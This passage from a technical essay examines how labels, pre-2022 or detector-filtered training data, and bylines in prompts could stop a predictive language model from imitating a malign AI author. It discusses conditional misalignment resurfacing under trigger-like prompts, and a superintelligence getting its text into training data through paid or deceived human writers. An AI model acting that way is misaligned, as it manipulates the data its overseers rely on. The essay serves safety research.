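| No labels used | 76% | 99.7% |
| 28% | 47% | 99% |
| 3% | 9% | 90% |
| 0.1% | 0.3% | 24% |
| 0.001% | 0.003% | 0.3% |

The first two error rates in the table are 28% for a free detector and 3% for the best recent ones, measured on their test collections. With the better detector, a "human" label works well for fairly good text but fails for superhuman text, because a label that is right 97% of the time can't outweigh 1,000-to-1 evidence against it. To bring the risk in the right-hand column below 1%, the developer would have to mislabel no more than about three in 100,000 AI documents.

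The calculation also assumes that errors are equally common at every level of quality, but they may be more common in excellent work. The minimum spanning tree paper lists three human authors, although an AI supplied the main ideas, so labels based on bylines would be misleading for the kind of document users want.

Users may still put false labels in their prompts. Hubinger and his co-authors consider this safe if the model has learned to predict only its training data, where labels are always true, because it would then treat a label in a prompt as true. They recommend that developers commit to using true labels and make this commitment as obvious to the model as possible, so that it doesn't predict that future data will contain false ones.

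This could fail if the model learns to predict any stream of text that resembles its training data, including prompts. It might then recognise that users often invent labels. A paper by Gao and colleagues includes the addresses they invented as labels, and later models may train on it. A faked label can also be part of a deception, like any other evidence in a prompt.

If the "human" label were never wrong, a good predictor given that label would have to predict what a human would write, however hard the task. Such labels might help a user get the best work that people could produce, but if the user asked for anything beyond that, the model would produce a human's failed attempt.

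### Documents with several authors

A single label for a whole document doesn't work when people and AI systems write it together. Labelling smaller pieces is possible if somebody records the writing as it happens. *Detecting LLM-Generated Tokens in Human--LLM Coauthored Text* (2026) uses 1,445 stories and essays that 63 volunteers wrote with an AI, and a record of whether the person or the AI wrote each character. *Operation-Guided Progressive Human-to-AI Text Transformation Benchmark for Multi-Granularity AI-Text Detection* (2026) also takes its labels from the editing process, in which an AI rewrites chosen sentences of a human text.

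The two collections label authorship differently. In the volunteers' texts, a word counts as human-written if a person typed its first letter, even if the AI completed it. In the rewritten texts, every word of a rewritten sentence counts as AI-written, even words the AI kept from the original. A developer who combined such data would train the model on an "AI" label with two different meanings.

Both schemes record who produced the words, but not who had the ideas. If a mathematician rewrites an AI's proof in her own words, the result counts as human text, but a hidden flaw in the argument could survive the rewriting. Separate labels for words and ideas would help, but only the people involved could reliably label the ideas, because a web crawler has no record of their drafts.

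### Post-training

Post-training can change which label the model expects and what it writes under each label. If developers train a model on answers by an AI assistant, it may come to expect every document to have an AI author. If they label those answers "human", or leave labels out, the model may start to write like an assistant even when the user asks for text by a human. Hubinger and colleagues listed the effect of post-training on predicted labels as an open question.

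Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026) offer a partial remedy in *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*. They pretrained models on documents preceded by notes on topic, field, action and names. In post-training, they kept the notes but excluded them from the training loss, so the model learned to write a good answer for a given note without learning to prefer the notes in the new examples. Ordinary post-training makes a model's stories much more alike. With this method, a 2.5-billion-parameter model kept about 85% of the variety that ordinary post-training removed.

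The same method could preserve the model's estimate of who is writing, but not the meaning of the labels, because post-training still changes the text that follows each one. Developers would also have to label the assistant's answers as AI-written, so that post-training mainly changes the text that follows that label. Nobody has tested whether the model would then still predict human writing after a human label.

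Labelling also doesn't remove the model's ability to imitate a misaligned AI. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) examined models that seemed well behaved after attempts to prevent emergent misalignment. The harmful behaviour returned when prompts resembled the bad training data, for example by including insecure code. Similarly, a model that has learned to confine dangerous AI text to an "AI" label might produce it without the label if a prompt contains enough other signs of such text.

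### Predicting statements instead of documents

LawZero's Scientist AI would avoid the problem by judging statements instead of continuing documents. Bengio and colleagues trace the danger to imitation training, which may teach a model human drives such as self-preservation, and to post-training that rewards answers for their effect on the people judging them. They would not train their predictor on feedback from its deployed answers, so that training does not reward it for influencing what happens.

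A label marks who wrote a document, but the model still learns to write what that author would write. LawZero's design separates the claim itself, C, from the fact that somebody wrote it, W. The predictor treats W as evidence about C:

P(C | W) = P(C) P(W | C) / [P(C) P(W | C) + P(not C) P(W | not C)]

Suppose a paper claims that a safety method works, and the predictor gives this a 10% chance of being true before reading anything (all figures are invented). A careful researcher has a 90% chance of making the claim if it is true and a 5% chance if it is false, so reading it in her paper raises the predictor's estimate to 67%. A manipulative AI has a 90% chance of making the claim whether or not it is true, so reading it in the AI's paper leaves the estimate at 10%.

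The predictor still has to infer who wrote a text, but it uses the inference to determine how much weight to give the text's claims. If it correctly infers that a malign AI wrote a paper, it gives the paper's claims less weight, whereas a language model that makes the same inference continues the paper as the malign AI would.

With these labels, a user who wants to know whether something is true doesn't need the model to imitate an author. A user who wants a new proof or research plan still needs somebody or something to write it. Bengio and colleagues assign creative work to separate code that people can inspect, and use the predictor to check what that code does. If that code used an ordinary language model to propose ideas, the model could still imitate a misaligned AI, and safety would depend on the predictor catching the result.

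Users could also bring imitation back through the questions they ask. For example, they could ask for the probability that the next word of a document is "therefore". Someone who asked this about every possible next word, chose one and repeated the process would have turned the predictor back into a language model, which would again have to infer who is writing.

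## Training only on human-written text

Removing AI-written text from the training data is a stricter remedy than labeling it, which relies on the model to distinguish it from human writing. A developer could use only text collected before AI writing became common, or run an AI-text detector on newer text and discard whatever it flags.

Hubinger and colleagues suggest that a model trained this way might learn that its "camera", the process that collects its data, records only human writing, however much AI systems write elsewhere, and so never predict an AI author. The training data would include a lot of human writing about AI, such as news reports on chatbots and papers on how to train them, but nothing written by a chatbot. Tice and colleagues filtered out discussion of AI, but here it has to stay in the data, because a model that had never heard of AI could not learn that its camera leaves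 out AI-written text.

Only filtering gives a model evidence that AI text is excluded from its training data; a date cutoff mainly makes AI authors rarer in that data. A corpus that ends in 2021 contains little AI prose because AI systems had written little by then. Nothing in it suggests that AI text is kept out, so if a user asks a model trained on it for a page from 2030, the model may well predict a page written by an AI. A filtered corpus from 2026 includes reports that AI systems write a large share of new pages, but it contains none of those pages. The obvious explanation is a filter, which might still be in place in 2030.

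### Text from before ChatGPT

Developers can start from an existing dataset. *DataComp-LM* (2024) introduced DCLM-Pool, which contains 340 terabytes of compressed text from Common Crawl's copies of the web from 2013 to 2022. It excluded text from 2023 onward to keep out large amounts of AI text and to hold newer text in reserve. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) still used the pool for its experiments, and expects it to contain only a small amount of AI text.

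Much of this text is repetitive or poor. According to *Nemotron-CC* (2024), the filtered corpus researchers made from the pool has 3.8 trillion tokens, but only about 1 trillion remain after removing near-duplicates. Meta trained Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens. To reach that amount without newer web text, a developer would have to accept weaker pages, train on the same text several times, or add books and other sources.

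The raw supply is much larger. A later revision of *Will we run out of data?* (2022) estimates that the whole indexed web held about 510 trillion tokens in 2024, with a range of 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion. That total includes AI-written text. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* also found signs that discarding low-quality text matters less as developers use more computing power. If so, developers could use more of the old web than today's corpora include.

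The Lab News column *Lab Babble* compares the Internet Archive, which holds more than a trillion pages, to low-background steel, made before the first nuclear explosions. Makers of radiation detectors value this steel because it contains no fallout. Like the steel, old text can only become scarcer. Common Crawl honours deletion requests and periodically removes material, and the Internet Archive suffered a major cyberattack in 2024. Hubinger and colleagues suggested in 2023 that developers could use the text available then to build datasets rich enough to train models far into the future.

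### Models that know only the past

Some researchers choose much earlier cutoffs. They call the results vintage or history language models, and most build them to study the past or to test forecasting, not for safety. A model trained on text about the 2008 crash can't be fairly tested on forecasting it, so the ChronoGPT family has a version for every year from 1999 to 2024, each trained only on text available by its date. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) describes that family and adds models trained on Polish text from before 1918, and *Lüshi-1840* (2026) does something similar for Classical Chinese. For the 2023 argument, such models are useful for testing whether a cutoff keeps out later text and what the model loses because of it.

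One of the largest language models trained only on historical text is talkie-1930, which has 13 billion parameters and was trained on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, compared it with a "modern twin" that had the same architecture and used the same amount of computation but was trained on the modern web. The old model did about as well on basic language understanding and numeracy, but worse on knowledge. Removing questions that nobody in 1930 could have answered roughly halved the gap. Scanning errors in the training text probably explain part of the rest. In a controlled test, text from conventional scanning software gave 30% of the learning efficiency of human transcriptions, and simple cleaning raised that to 70%.

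Luo, Shinnick and colleagues trained a model, TypewriterLM, on 54 billion tokens, mostly from books in Harvard's library (*A Language Model from 1913*, 2026). The table gives its accuracy on multiple-choice tests, where guessing would score about 25%.

| Base model | Text up to | Parameters | School science, easier | School science, harder | Everyday situations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 7.2 billion | 43% | 28% | 36% |
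| talkie-1930 | 1930 | 13 billion | 56% | 36% | 50% |
| GPT-2 XL | 2019 | 1.6 billion | 51% | 28% | 49% |
| Qwen3-4B | 2025 | 4 billion | 77% | 52% | 66% |

The tests favour modern models. When Luo and colleagues rewrote some of the everyday situations in 1800s prose, TypewriterLM's score rose from 36% to 40% and Qwen3-4B's fell from 66% to 54%. Even so, a model trained only on text from the distant past is too weak for superhuman research. talkie-1930 can write short computer programs after seeing examples, but its only correct programs are single lines or small changes to those examples.

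Some later text also got into both projects' training data. talkie-1930 learned some details of the Second World War and the United Nations. TypewriterLM learned of the 1964 Civil Rights Act, which Luo and colleagues traced to a faulty date. For journals and other series, the library record may give the year the series began, so a volume from the 1960s can be mistaken for one from before 1913. In Luo and colleagues' test, at most 0.9% of the models' answers about later events showed real knowledge of the event, but most of the models also showed little knowledge of events before their cutoffs.

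Web crawls are easier to date than library books. A page that Common Crawl copied in 2021 can't contain text from 2023, whatever date the page displays. A cutoff just before ChatGPT's release should therefore exclude later text much more reliably than a cutoff in 1913.

### What a 2022 cutoff would give up

A model whose training data stopped at the end of 2022 would lack far less general knowledge than a vintage model, but it would lack almost everything recent in fast-moving fields, including the 2023 paper that sets out this problem and all the experiments on large models since. Making the model larger would not make up for the missing text. *Wieszcz-XIX* cites research from 2021 which found that models do worse on text from after their training period and that scale alone doesn't fix this.

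Users could paste recent papers into the prompt, but that would bring back much of what the cutoff removed, because AI helped write many of those papers and their contents would reveal how far AI has advanced.

In return, the user gets a lower spoofing floor. Hubinger and colleagues propose training only on text from the past and asking only about the time up to the present. The floor then depends on how likely a malign superintelligence seemed at the cutoff, which should be lower than how likely it seems now. If it seemed a hundred times less likely at the cutoff, a 50% chance of a malign author would fall to about 1%.

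A compromise would be to train on everything and ask only about the past. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of prompting a model trained on news up to 2022 with a report of a nuclear war in 2020. The training data show that no such war happened. The model might continue the report as if it were true, but it might also treat it as fiction, or as evidence that a superintelligence has been tampering with the record.

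### Machine text from before 2022

Some text from before ChatGPT was machine-generated. Thompson, Dhaliwal and colleagues (2024) found in *A Shocking Amount of the Web is Machine Translated* that machine translations make up a large fraction of all web text in languages with little other material online, much of it apparently from low-quality English originals. According to *The Rise of AI-Generated Content in Wikipedia*, the Cebuano and Swedish editions of Wikipedia contain millions of automatically generated pages. People were also using GPT-2 and GPT-3 to generate text by then.

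Visokay and colleagues estimate that between 0.8% and 4.9% of pages contained AI text in 2019, depending on how central the site was. Most of this is probably leftover detector error.

Clumsy machine translations are unlikely to make a model expect a superintelligent author, but chess games are a more serious exception. By 2022 the web already held a great many games played by programs far stronger than any human, and a detector trained on prose would not flag a list of moves. A model trained on web text up to 2022, or on text filtered by such a detector, could therefore learn that machines produce the best work in at least one field and that this work appears in its training data. A developer who wanted to train strictly on human-written text would have to remove those games too.

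### What a detector leaves behind

Filtering newer text keeps recent knowledge, but no detector catches everything. Let a be the share of AI pages before filtering, c the share of them that the detector catches and f the share of human pages that it wrongly discards. If all pages are equally long, the AI share afterwards is

a(1 − c) / [a(1 − c) + (1 − a)(1 − f)]

In the August 2026 estimate for the web, 24 of every 100 pages contain AI text. A detector that catches 97% of those pages and hardly ever mistakes human text for AI text would leave 0.72 of them beside about 76 human pages, so about 0.9% of the remaining pages would contain AI text. The table gives results for other catch rates and the number of AI pages left in a crawl of a billion pages.

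| AI pages caught | AI share after filtering | AI pages left from a billion-page crawl |
|---|---|---|
| 72% | 8.1% | 67 million |
| 80% | 5.9% | 48 million |
| 97% | 0.9% | 7.2 million |
| 99.9% | 0.03% | 240,000 |

The best detectors reach 97% on text written entirely by an AI, but the rate may be closer to 80% when an AI writes up a human's ideas. Much recent research is written this way.

### Why a small remainder matters

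Hubinger and colleagues point out that if any AI text gets into the training data, "never predict any AI data" no longer fits that data, so the model is very unlikely to learn it. The training penalty favors reserving some probability for AI authors. Suppose a model reserves 0.9%. This raises the penalty on a whole human document by at most −ln(0.991), or about 0.009. On an AI document, the penalty is at most −ln(0.009), or about 4.7, higher than if the model had assigned all its probability to the correct author from the start.

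Suppose AI prose is slightly easier to predict for a model that expects an AI author, by 0.05 nats per token (an invented figure). Over 1,000 tokens, the extra loss would be 50 nats for a model that ruled out AI authors and at most 4.7 for one that allowed for them. Training therefore strongly favours allowing for AI authors. If only one document in a million came from an AI, the 4.7 would rise to 13.8, still well below 50. The total gain would be tiny, though, and a real network might never learn something so rare. Nobody knows how rare AI text would have to be for that to happen.

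The AI text that a detector misses is also not a random sample. It is the text that most resembles human writing, including drafts that experts have revised. Much of the best AI-assisted research belongs in that group, so the filter may remove roofers' advertisements but keep an AI-assisted paper on minimum spanning trees.

Even if the AI-written text that filtering misses is random, the original problem returns when the model is asked for superhuman work. As with false labels, a 3% error rate is too high for the filtering to outweigh 1,000-to-1 evidence that the author is an AI.

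### How open corpora treat AI text

No well-known open corpus seems designed to train a model that never predicts an AI. *Nemotron-CC* deliberately adds model-written text. *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025), a collection of openly licensed text, leaves out datasets that language models generated, but it does so because those models had trained on unlicensed text, which made the legal status of their output unclear.

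FineWeb, one of the most widely used web corpora, includes text from the years after ChatGPT's release. *FineWeb*, Hugging Face's report on the first version, says there was no foolproof way to detect AI text. Hugging Face instead counted words and phrases such as "delve" and "rich tapestry", whose frequency was steady until early 2023 and then rose steeply. It also trained two small models on text from each crawl. Models trained on the latest crawls did well, so the report concludes that AI text did no drastic harm at that scale, but it leaves open whether this holds for much larger models.

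Quality filters are a poor substitute for a detector of AI-written text. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) studied Nepenthes, a tool that traps AI companies' crawlers in an endless maze of generated pages. The study searched two Common Crawl crawls and found 36 of these pages, one of which had passed FineWeb's filters. That is a low rate, but the pages are meant to be worthless. Fluent prose from a good chatbot should pass the same filters much more often.

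*Code2Doc* (2025), a collection of software documentation, is unusual in looking for AI text directly. It scores each sample for stock phrases, very uniform formatting and unusually complete sections, and flags 387 samples, or 2.9%. Rules like these catch careless AI text with very little computation, but they would miss text from an AI told to write differently and would flag thorough documentation written by a person.

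### What filtering throws away

The most accurate detectors now discard very little human-written English. But the free detector used for the 24% estimate would discard 3.4 of the 76 human-written pages in the example if they were all in English, and far more if they were bilingual.

The loss would be greater in science. A filter that removed every paper with signs of AI assistance would leave a model with about a ninth of the newest biomedical research. A filter that removed only papers written mainly by an AI would keep most of the research, but also much AI prose and some AI reasoning. In mathematics, any effective filter would remove the AI-written proofs of 2026. A model learns from those proofs to expect an AI author, but it also learns the mathematics.

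Developers would also have to stop adding AI text on purpose, which is a commercial problem. In *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) had models rephrase web pages and found that the result trained other models better than carefully selected web text did. They released 486 billion tokens of it. In *How to Synthesize Text Data without Model Collapse?*, Zhu, Cheng and colleagues found instead that models did worse as the share of synthetic text rose. Whether synthetic text helps probably depends on how people make it. A company with a method that works is unlikely to give it up to change what a model infers about a text's author.

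### Model collapse

A better-known reason to filter out AI-written text is to avoid model collapse, the decline that can set in when each generation of models learns from the previous generation's output. Rare information is lost first. If a fact appears in one document in 10,000 and a model generates 10,000 documents, there is a 37% chance that none of them contains it. A successor trained only on those documents can't learn the fact, and neither can any model after it.

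The danger of model collapse now looks smaller than the headlines of 2024 suggested. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, reviewed 28 papers and found eight definitions of collapse, some of which conflict. Many of the worst predictions assume that developers delete all earlier data and train each model only on its predecessor's output, which nobody does. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) reports that collapse is inevitable in that case, but that a large enough share of real data keeps models stable. Schaeffer and colleagues still take the loss of rare material seriously. *Context Collapse* (2026) also describes a dissenting theoretical result that as little as 0.1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving with more data.

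The 0.9% that a good detector leaves behind is probably tolerable for a developer who worries only about model collapse, especially if the training data includes old human text, but not for one who wants the model to rule out AI authors. So although companies have a reason to filter for quality, that filtering alone won't produce the corpus that the 2023 proposal needs.

### What the model could work out anyway

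Even if a filter worked perfectly, the model might learn the wrong rule from the filtered data. Hubinger and colleagues stress that nobody understands how models generalise the details of the process that produced their data. The model could learn that humans wrote all the text it sees, or that the text is whatever a detector classifies as human writing. Both rules fit every training document, but the second also allows text from a superintelligence that writes like a person.

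Counting how many AI-written pages get past the filter should help. If AI systems wrote 240 million pages of a crawl and the filter caught them all, a model given both facts could infer with 95% confidence that the filter misses fewer than about one AI-written page in 80 million. That would easily outweigh a likelihood ratio of 1,000. But the estimate comes from ordinary pages, and the model might not apply it to an author much more capable than any whose pages the filter has processed.

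A model trained only on text from before a cutoff date can still infer that other advanced AIs may exist. Text up to 2022 includes many forecasts of advanced AI, and a model trained on it can infer from a 2026 prompt that four years have passed. If the model recognises that it is a capable language model, it can also infer that somebody knows how to build one, and that others may have built more. Hubinger and colleagues add that this reasoning could affect prompts about a different past. If a user describes a fire that destroys the chip industry in 2015, a model that takes its own existence into account might predict only histories in which somebody builds the model anyway.

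The article that ended by naming "an AI writer" is weak evidence that a cutoff would not be enough. It was generated by text-davinci-002, which dates from early 2022, when there was far less AI text to learn from. A proper test would train two base models on the same discussion of AI, include AI-written text in the data for only one of them, and measure how often each predicts an AI author. As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published such a test.

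### Human writers as a channel

Hubinger and colleagues' last objection, which they call perhaps the most fatal, is that a malign superintelligence that wanted its words in the training data could get people to write them through payment, deception or persuasion. The resulting page would have a human author by any test, so a model that had learned to predict only human writing could still predict it.

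With a perfect filter, the spoofing floor depends on the chance that the AI would fake the evidence through people, rather than the chance that it would fake it at all. If the AI's existence and genuine evidence each have a probability of one in a million, and one such AI in ten would work through people, the chance of a malign source falls from 50% to 9%. This is a real improvement, but an AI able to fake the collapse of an industry could presumably find people willing to write for it, so one in ten may be too low.

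Nobody has observed an AI doing this on purpose to influence a predictor, but milder forms are common. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) cites a 2023 finding of AI-generated text in annotations that researchers had paid people to write. The mathematician who rewrites an AI's proof in her own words is another example.

It is hard to keep AI out of the vintage models' training, even when every source is a century old. Levine and colleagues found that modern AI transcription tools are more accurate than older scanning software but tend to insert modern facts into old pages. They also used Claude to judge talkie's answers during post-training, after which an early version replied in the numbered lists typical of a chatbot. Luo and colleagues tried to prevent this by allowing only answers made from the words of a historical passage, plus a few function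 words, but Claude wrote the first thousand questions, which people then checked.

Web text from before 2022 offers better protection against a manipulative AI than any filter, because the AI systems of the time were too weak to recruit human writers. This protection covers the training data, but not a document the user requests if the model predicts that more capable AIs exist by that document's date.

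## Naming a human author or a trusted institution in the prompt

A user who can't change a model's training data can still make a prompt seem to come from a person, most simply by adding a byline, a university's web address or the name of a respected institution. By Bayes' rule, such a detail makes a human author more likely if it appears more often in human-written text than in AI-written text.

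### Names the model knows

The effect of a byline depends on what the model has learned about the name. For a famous mathematician, the training data may include her papers, lectures and interviews, so the model can predict her usual methods, the problems she cares about and her favourite phrases. An invented name such as "Dr Helen Marsh" suggests little more than an English-speaking academic. It also doesn't rule out an AI author, since AI-written pages carry invented names too.

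Desai and colleagues found that models mostly recognise only writers they are familiar with. Models also seem to recognise a style more easily than they imitate it, so a model is unlikely to imitate someone well if it can't recognise them. A user could ask an assistant how familiar it is with a person before relying on the name, though a base model may not give a sensible answer.

A known name, like a "human" label, limits how good the text can be. If the prompt describes something no person could have written alone, the model has to infer how the named person produced it, and the most ordinary explanation is now that they used an AI.

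### The ARC example

In the 2023 example, adding "ARC Technical Report" to a title changed text-davinci-003's answer. Hubinger and colleagues inferred that the model assigned a higher probability to a document solving alignment, or at least claiming to, if it came from ARC.

The two answers were single samples from a fine-tuned model, and their prompts differed in more than the institution. The words "Technical Report" and the heading "Introduction" could have had the same effect under any name. ARC was founded in 2021, so a model released in 2022 was probably trained on little of its writing. The researchers also tried some of the prompts on davinci, an older base model, but it mostly repeated itself or reproduced memorised text. An earlier version of their paper used a future date instead of ARC's name, but they removed that example after further tests made them doubt that the effect was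 real. They report no such tests of ARC's name.

The example also concerned whether the author would attempt a solution, not whether the author was human. Naming an AI company in the prompt might now make the model more likely to predict an AI author, since OpenAI and Anthropic have released many AI-written proofs.

### What a university address is worth

In Pew's survey, 1.0% of pages on .edu sites and 9.4% of pages on .com sites contained AI text. The odds of AI text are therefore about 1 to 99 on .edu sites and 1 to 10 on .com sites, or about ten times lower on .edu sites. The table shows the probability of an AI author when this tenfold reduction is applied to the earlier invented example, in which AI systems write 24% of documents and the requested quality is either 10 or 1,000 times as common in AI documents as in human ones.

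| Effect of the named source on the odds | Quality 10 times as common in AI text | Quality 1,000 times as common in AI text |
|---|---|---|
| No source named | 76% | 99.7% |
| Divides them by 10, like a .edu address | 24% | 97% |
| Divides them by 100 | 3% | 76% |
| Divides them by 10,000 | 0.03% | 3% |

A .edu address is enough to make a human the more likely author of fairly good work, but it makes almost no difference for superhuman work. For the risk in the right-hand column to fall below 1%, the source would have to divide the odds by about 31,000.

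Five details that each divided the odds by ten would be enough if they were independent, but they rarely are. Someone who puts an AI-written paper on a university site will probably also put a professor's name and a departmental heading on it, so once the address is in the prompt, the other details add little. For work that people can do, the calculation may overstate the probability of an AI author. Good human research makes up a far larger share of university sites than of the web as a whole, so the likelihood ratio among .edu pages could be much lower than 1,000. If it were 100, the probability would fall from 97% to 76%.

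The benefit of naming a newspaper in the prompt varies with the paper's size and the type of article. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (Russell, Karpinska and colleagues, 2025) breaks down the results of the newspaper audit cited earlier. Pangram's detector found AI text in 1.7% of articles from papers with a print circulation above 100,000 and in 9.3% of those from smaller papers, so naming a large paper instead of a smaller one divides the odds of AI text by about six. But at the New York Times, the Washington Post and the Wall Street Journal, the detector flagged 4.6% of opinion pieces and only 0.7% of other articles. A prompt that names one of these papers and asks for an opinion piece therefore loses most of the benefit of the name.

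### How faithfully models imitate named writers

A name helps only if the model then writes as that person would. The most favourable results come from imitating famous novelists. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) had students and graduates of leading creative-writing programmes write passages of up to 450 words in the style of 50 prize-winning authors. They gave GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro the same instructions, with 20 sample passages, a description of the author's style and an outline of the content. For 30 living authors, they also fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o on each author's complete works.

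Readers then compared the AI's passage with a human imitator's without knowing which was which. The table shows how often they chose the AI passage, and what share of AI passages Pangram's detector flagged as AI-written. The readers' figures for prompted models are converted from the study's odds ratios.

| Judgement | Prompted models | Models fine-tuned on one author |
|---|---|---|
| Expert readers found the AI closer to the author's style | 29% | 74% |
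| General readers found the AI closer to the author's style | 51% | 80% |
| Expert readers found the AI better written | 27% | 58% |
| General readers found the AI better written | 57% | 70% |
| Pangram classed the passage as AI-written | 97% | 3% |

Fine-tuning on one author, which Hubinger and colleagues count as a form of conditioning, costs little (a median of $81, including the generated text). A model that writes like a particular novelist also produces fewer of the predictable phrases that suggest an AI author. In the earlier invented example, each such phrase multiplied the odds of an AI author by 1.8, so four would cancel a byline that divided the odds by ten. However, the study tested only short literary passages, and the outline supplied much of what happened in them. A model could reproduce a scientist's prose just as well without any of the scientist's judgement.

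Prompting works much worse for people who aren't famous. Gupta and Ishihara (2026), in *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?*, gave six models three product reviews by an Amazon customer and asked for a review of another kind of product in the same style. They repeated this for 100 customers with very consistent styles. For five of the models, a program that compares writing styles accepted at most 3% of the imitations as the customer's own work. It accepted 32.5% of Gemini 3 Pro's, but that model had copied hundreds of whole sentences from the samples, even when told not to.

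The difficulty extends beyond reviews. In *Authorship Impersonation via LLM Prompting does not Evade Authorship Verification Methods*, Zeng and Nini (2026) had GPT-4o rewrite emails, text messages and tweets in the style of real people. Established methods for checking authorship rejected the imitations, and some rejected them more accurately than they rejected text by a different person. The imitations used a more varied vocabulary than the people did, which helped the methods detect them.

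Including sample texts in the prompt can make the output look more human without making it a good imitation. In *Catch Me If You Can?* (2025), detectors classified fewer than 2% of Gemini 2.0 Flash's texts as human when the prompt contained no samples. With five samples, the share rose to between 19% and 54%, depending on the kind of text. For GPT-4o, it stayed below 1% on news, blogs and Reddit even with samples, but reached 17% on emails.

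### Base models and human openings

All of these prompting experiments used post-trained assistants, which have a strong style of their own. Base models may follow a human author more closely. *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (Anand, Singh and colleagues, 2026) compared base models with their post-trained versions by giving both the same human-written openings of abstracts, stories, opinion pieces, essays and news articles. The AI-text detector Pangram classed 9.2% of the base models' continuations as AI-written, compared with 98.5% of the post-trained models' continuations. Another detector, GPTZero, classed 2.9% and 84.5% as AI-written.

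The researchers found the same order by a second method that doesn't use a detector. This matters because detector companies may train their products mainly on text by assistants, which could make them bad at recognising base models. The second method measured how much of each continuation appeared word for word in a large collection of text from before 2023. In every genre, the overlap was highest for human text and lowest for the post-trained models. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) also found that a base version of Llama 3.1 matched the variety of human English better than any other model tested.

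Much of the assistant style seems to depend on one adjustable feature of the network. Anand and colleagues compared the average internal activity of each post-trained model with that of its base model, then removed the difference at one layer while the model wrote. This reduced the share of text that Pangram flagged as AI-written by 73 to 98 percentage points in eight of 11 models. A developer could use the method to keep a model's prose from contradicting a human byline, but it changes only the style and may leave the ideas unchanged.

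None of these base models received an author's name. *Generation, Evaluation, and Explanation of Novelists' Styles with Single-Token Prompts* (2025) has the nearest test. It fine-tuned GPT-Neo, a small older model, with a tag for each of five novelists, including Dickens and Austen. A classifier assigned 81% of the generated sentences to the intended novelist, against 20% expected by chance. A model can therefore learn to connect a name with a style, but single sentences are a weak test of whether it has learned how an author thinks.

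### Whether an expert's name improves the answer

People often begin a prompt with "You are an expert mathematician" to get a better answer. The evidence that this helps is mixed. *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* (Hu, Rostami and Thomason, 2026) found that short expert descriptions lowered accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, from 71.6% to 68.0%, and longer ones lowered it to 66.3%. In one case, a model correctly calculated that the probability of two dice totalling at least 3 is 35/36, but got it wrong when told to be a maths expert. Expert descriptions did improve writing and extracting information from text, where format and tone matter more.

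Other results are less discouraging. In *Principled Personas* (2025), expert descriptions either helped or made no significant difference on 78% to 100% of tasks, depending on the model and the description. But when prompted as an expert in a narrow field, Gemma-2-27B did worse on 22% of tasks and better on only half as many. *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?* (2026) reports that expert prompts slightly raised scores on requests for advice and slightly lowered them on requests to explain a concept, where the expert role tended to add jargon and unnecessary detail.

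A name can't add knowledge that the model lacks, but it might lead the model to use more of what it knows. Chess models, for example, played better after researchers shifted the models' internal estimate of the players' skill. An expert's name should therefore help most when the rest of the prompt looks like it was written by someone less able. But these experiments used general roles, so they don't show whether a real researcher's name would make a base model more accurate.

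### Human bylines on AI-written text

Many AI-written texts now appear under human names, so a byline is weaker evidence of human authorship than it was in 2023. Russell and colleagues examined 200 articles that Pangram had flagged, each from a different newspaper. In 193 (96.5%), the author had not disclosed any use of AI. If authors who don't use AI never mention it, the lack of a disclosure multiplies the odds of AI use by 0.965, so it is almost no evidence of a human author.

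These figures depend on the detector Pangram, which flagged only five of 5,029 opinion pieces published before December 2022, so false alarms explain little of the result. It is less certain how much AI contributed to the flagged articles. Pangram classed 43% of them as mixed, and some of those writers may have used AI only to edit a few passages.

A famous byline doesn't guarantee that a human wrote the text either. The share of opinion pieces flagged in the three national papers rose from 0.1% in 2022 to 3.4% in 2025, and some of the flagged pieces carried the names of Nobel laureates, senators and chief executives. Less than 0.5% of regular columnists' pieces were flagged. One small outlet, the Argonaut, published only articles that the detector classed as AI-generated, under the names of reporters who appear not to exist. Even an article that seemed to be a reporter's own work contained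 a quotation that an AI had apparently written.

A predictor trained on such pages learns that AI-written text often carries a human author's name. It can therefore predict an AI's reasoning even when the prompt names a well-known mathematician as the author, as with the minimum spanning tree paper.

### Evidence that is harder to fake

An early date is better evidence of a human author than a name is. AI systems wrote little in 2019, and what they wrote was poor, so a 2019 date lowers both the prior probability of an AI author and how strongly high quality suggests one. But a date typed into a prompt may be false, and an AI that rewrites an old essay may leave the old date in place.

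Some models may rely too heavily on such dates. Desai and colleagues found that Opus 5.5 correctly recognised AI prose in 80% of texts that expressed human ideas in an AI's words, but in only 35% of those it argued were too old to be AI-written. Part of that drop is to be expected, because the model would mostly make this argument when it had classified the text as human. The test that replaced every year with 2026 barely affected the strongest models, but the weaker DeepSeek V4.1 Flash changed its verdict on who had the ideas from human to AI in 29 of 190 texts.

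Giving superhuman work an early date also invents a past that may conflict with the model's training data. If alignment had been solved in 2019, later text would probably mention it, so a model trained on that text may treat a page presenting the solution as fiction.

Drafts, laboratory notes and letters between colleagues are also harder to produce than a byline. If such records existed for half of all human papers but only one in 100 AI-written ones (both figures are invented), finding one would divide the odds of an AI author by 50. A record and a .edu address together would reduce the probability that superhuman work has an AI author from 99.7% to 39%, if the two are independent. But an AI can write false drafts in minutes, so these records will lose their value as evidence if people start to demand them.

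Real drafts are better evidence about the author than a statement that drafts exist, because they give the model many pages of human prose. The low detection rates for base models that continued human openings suggest that this can work, at least for style. A researcher who put her own notes in the prompt and asked the model to continue them would probably get something close to what she might have written herself, which is useful but not superhuman.

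### Describing a world with fewer or safer AIs

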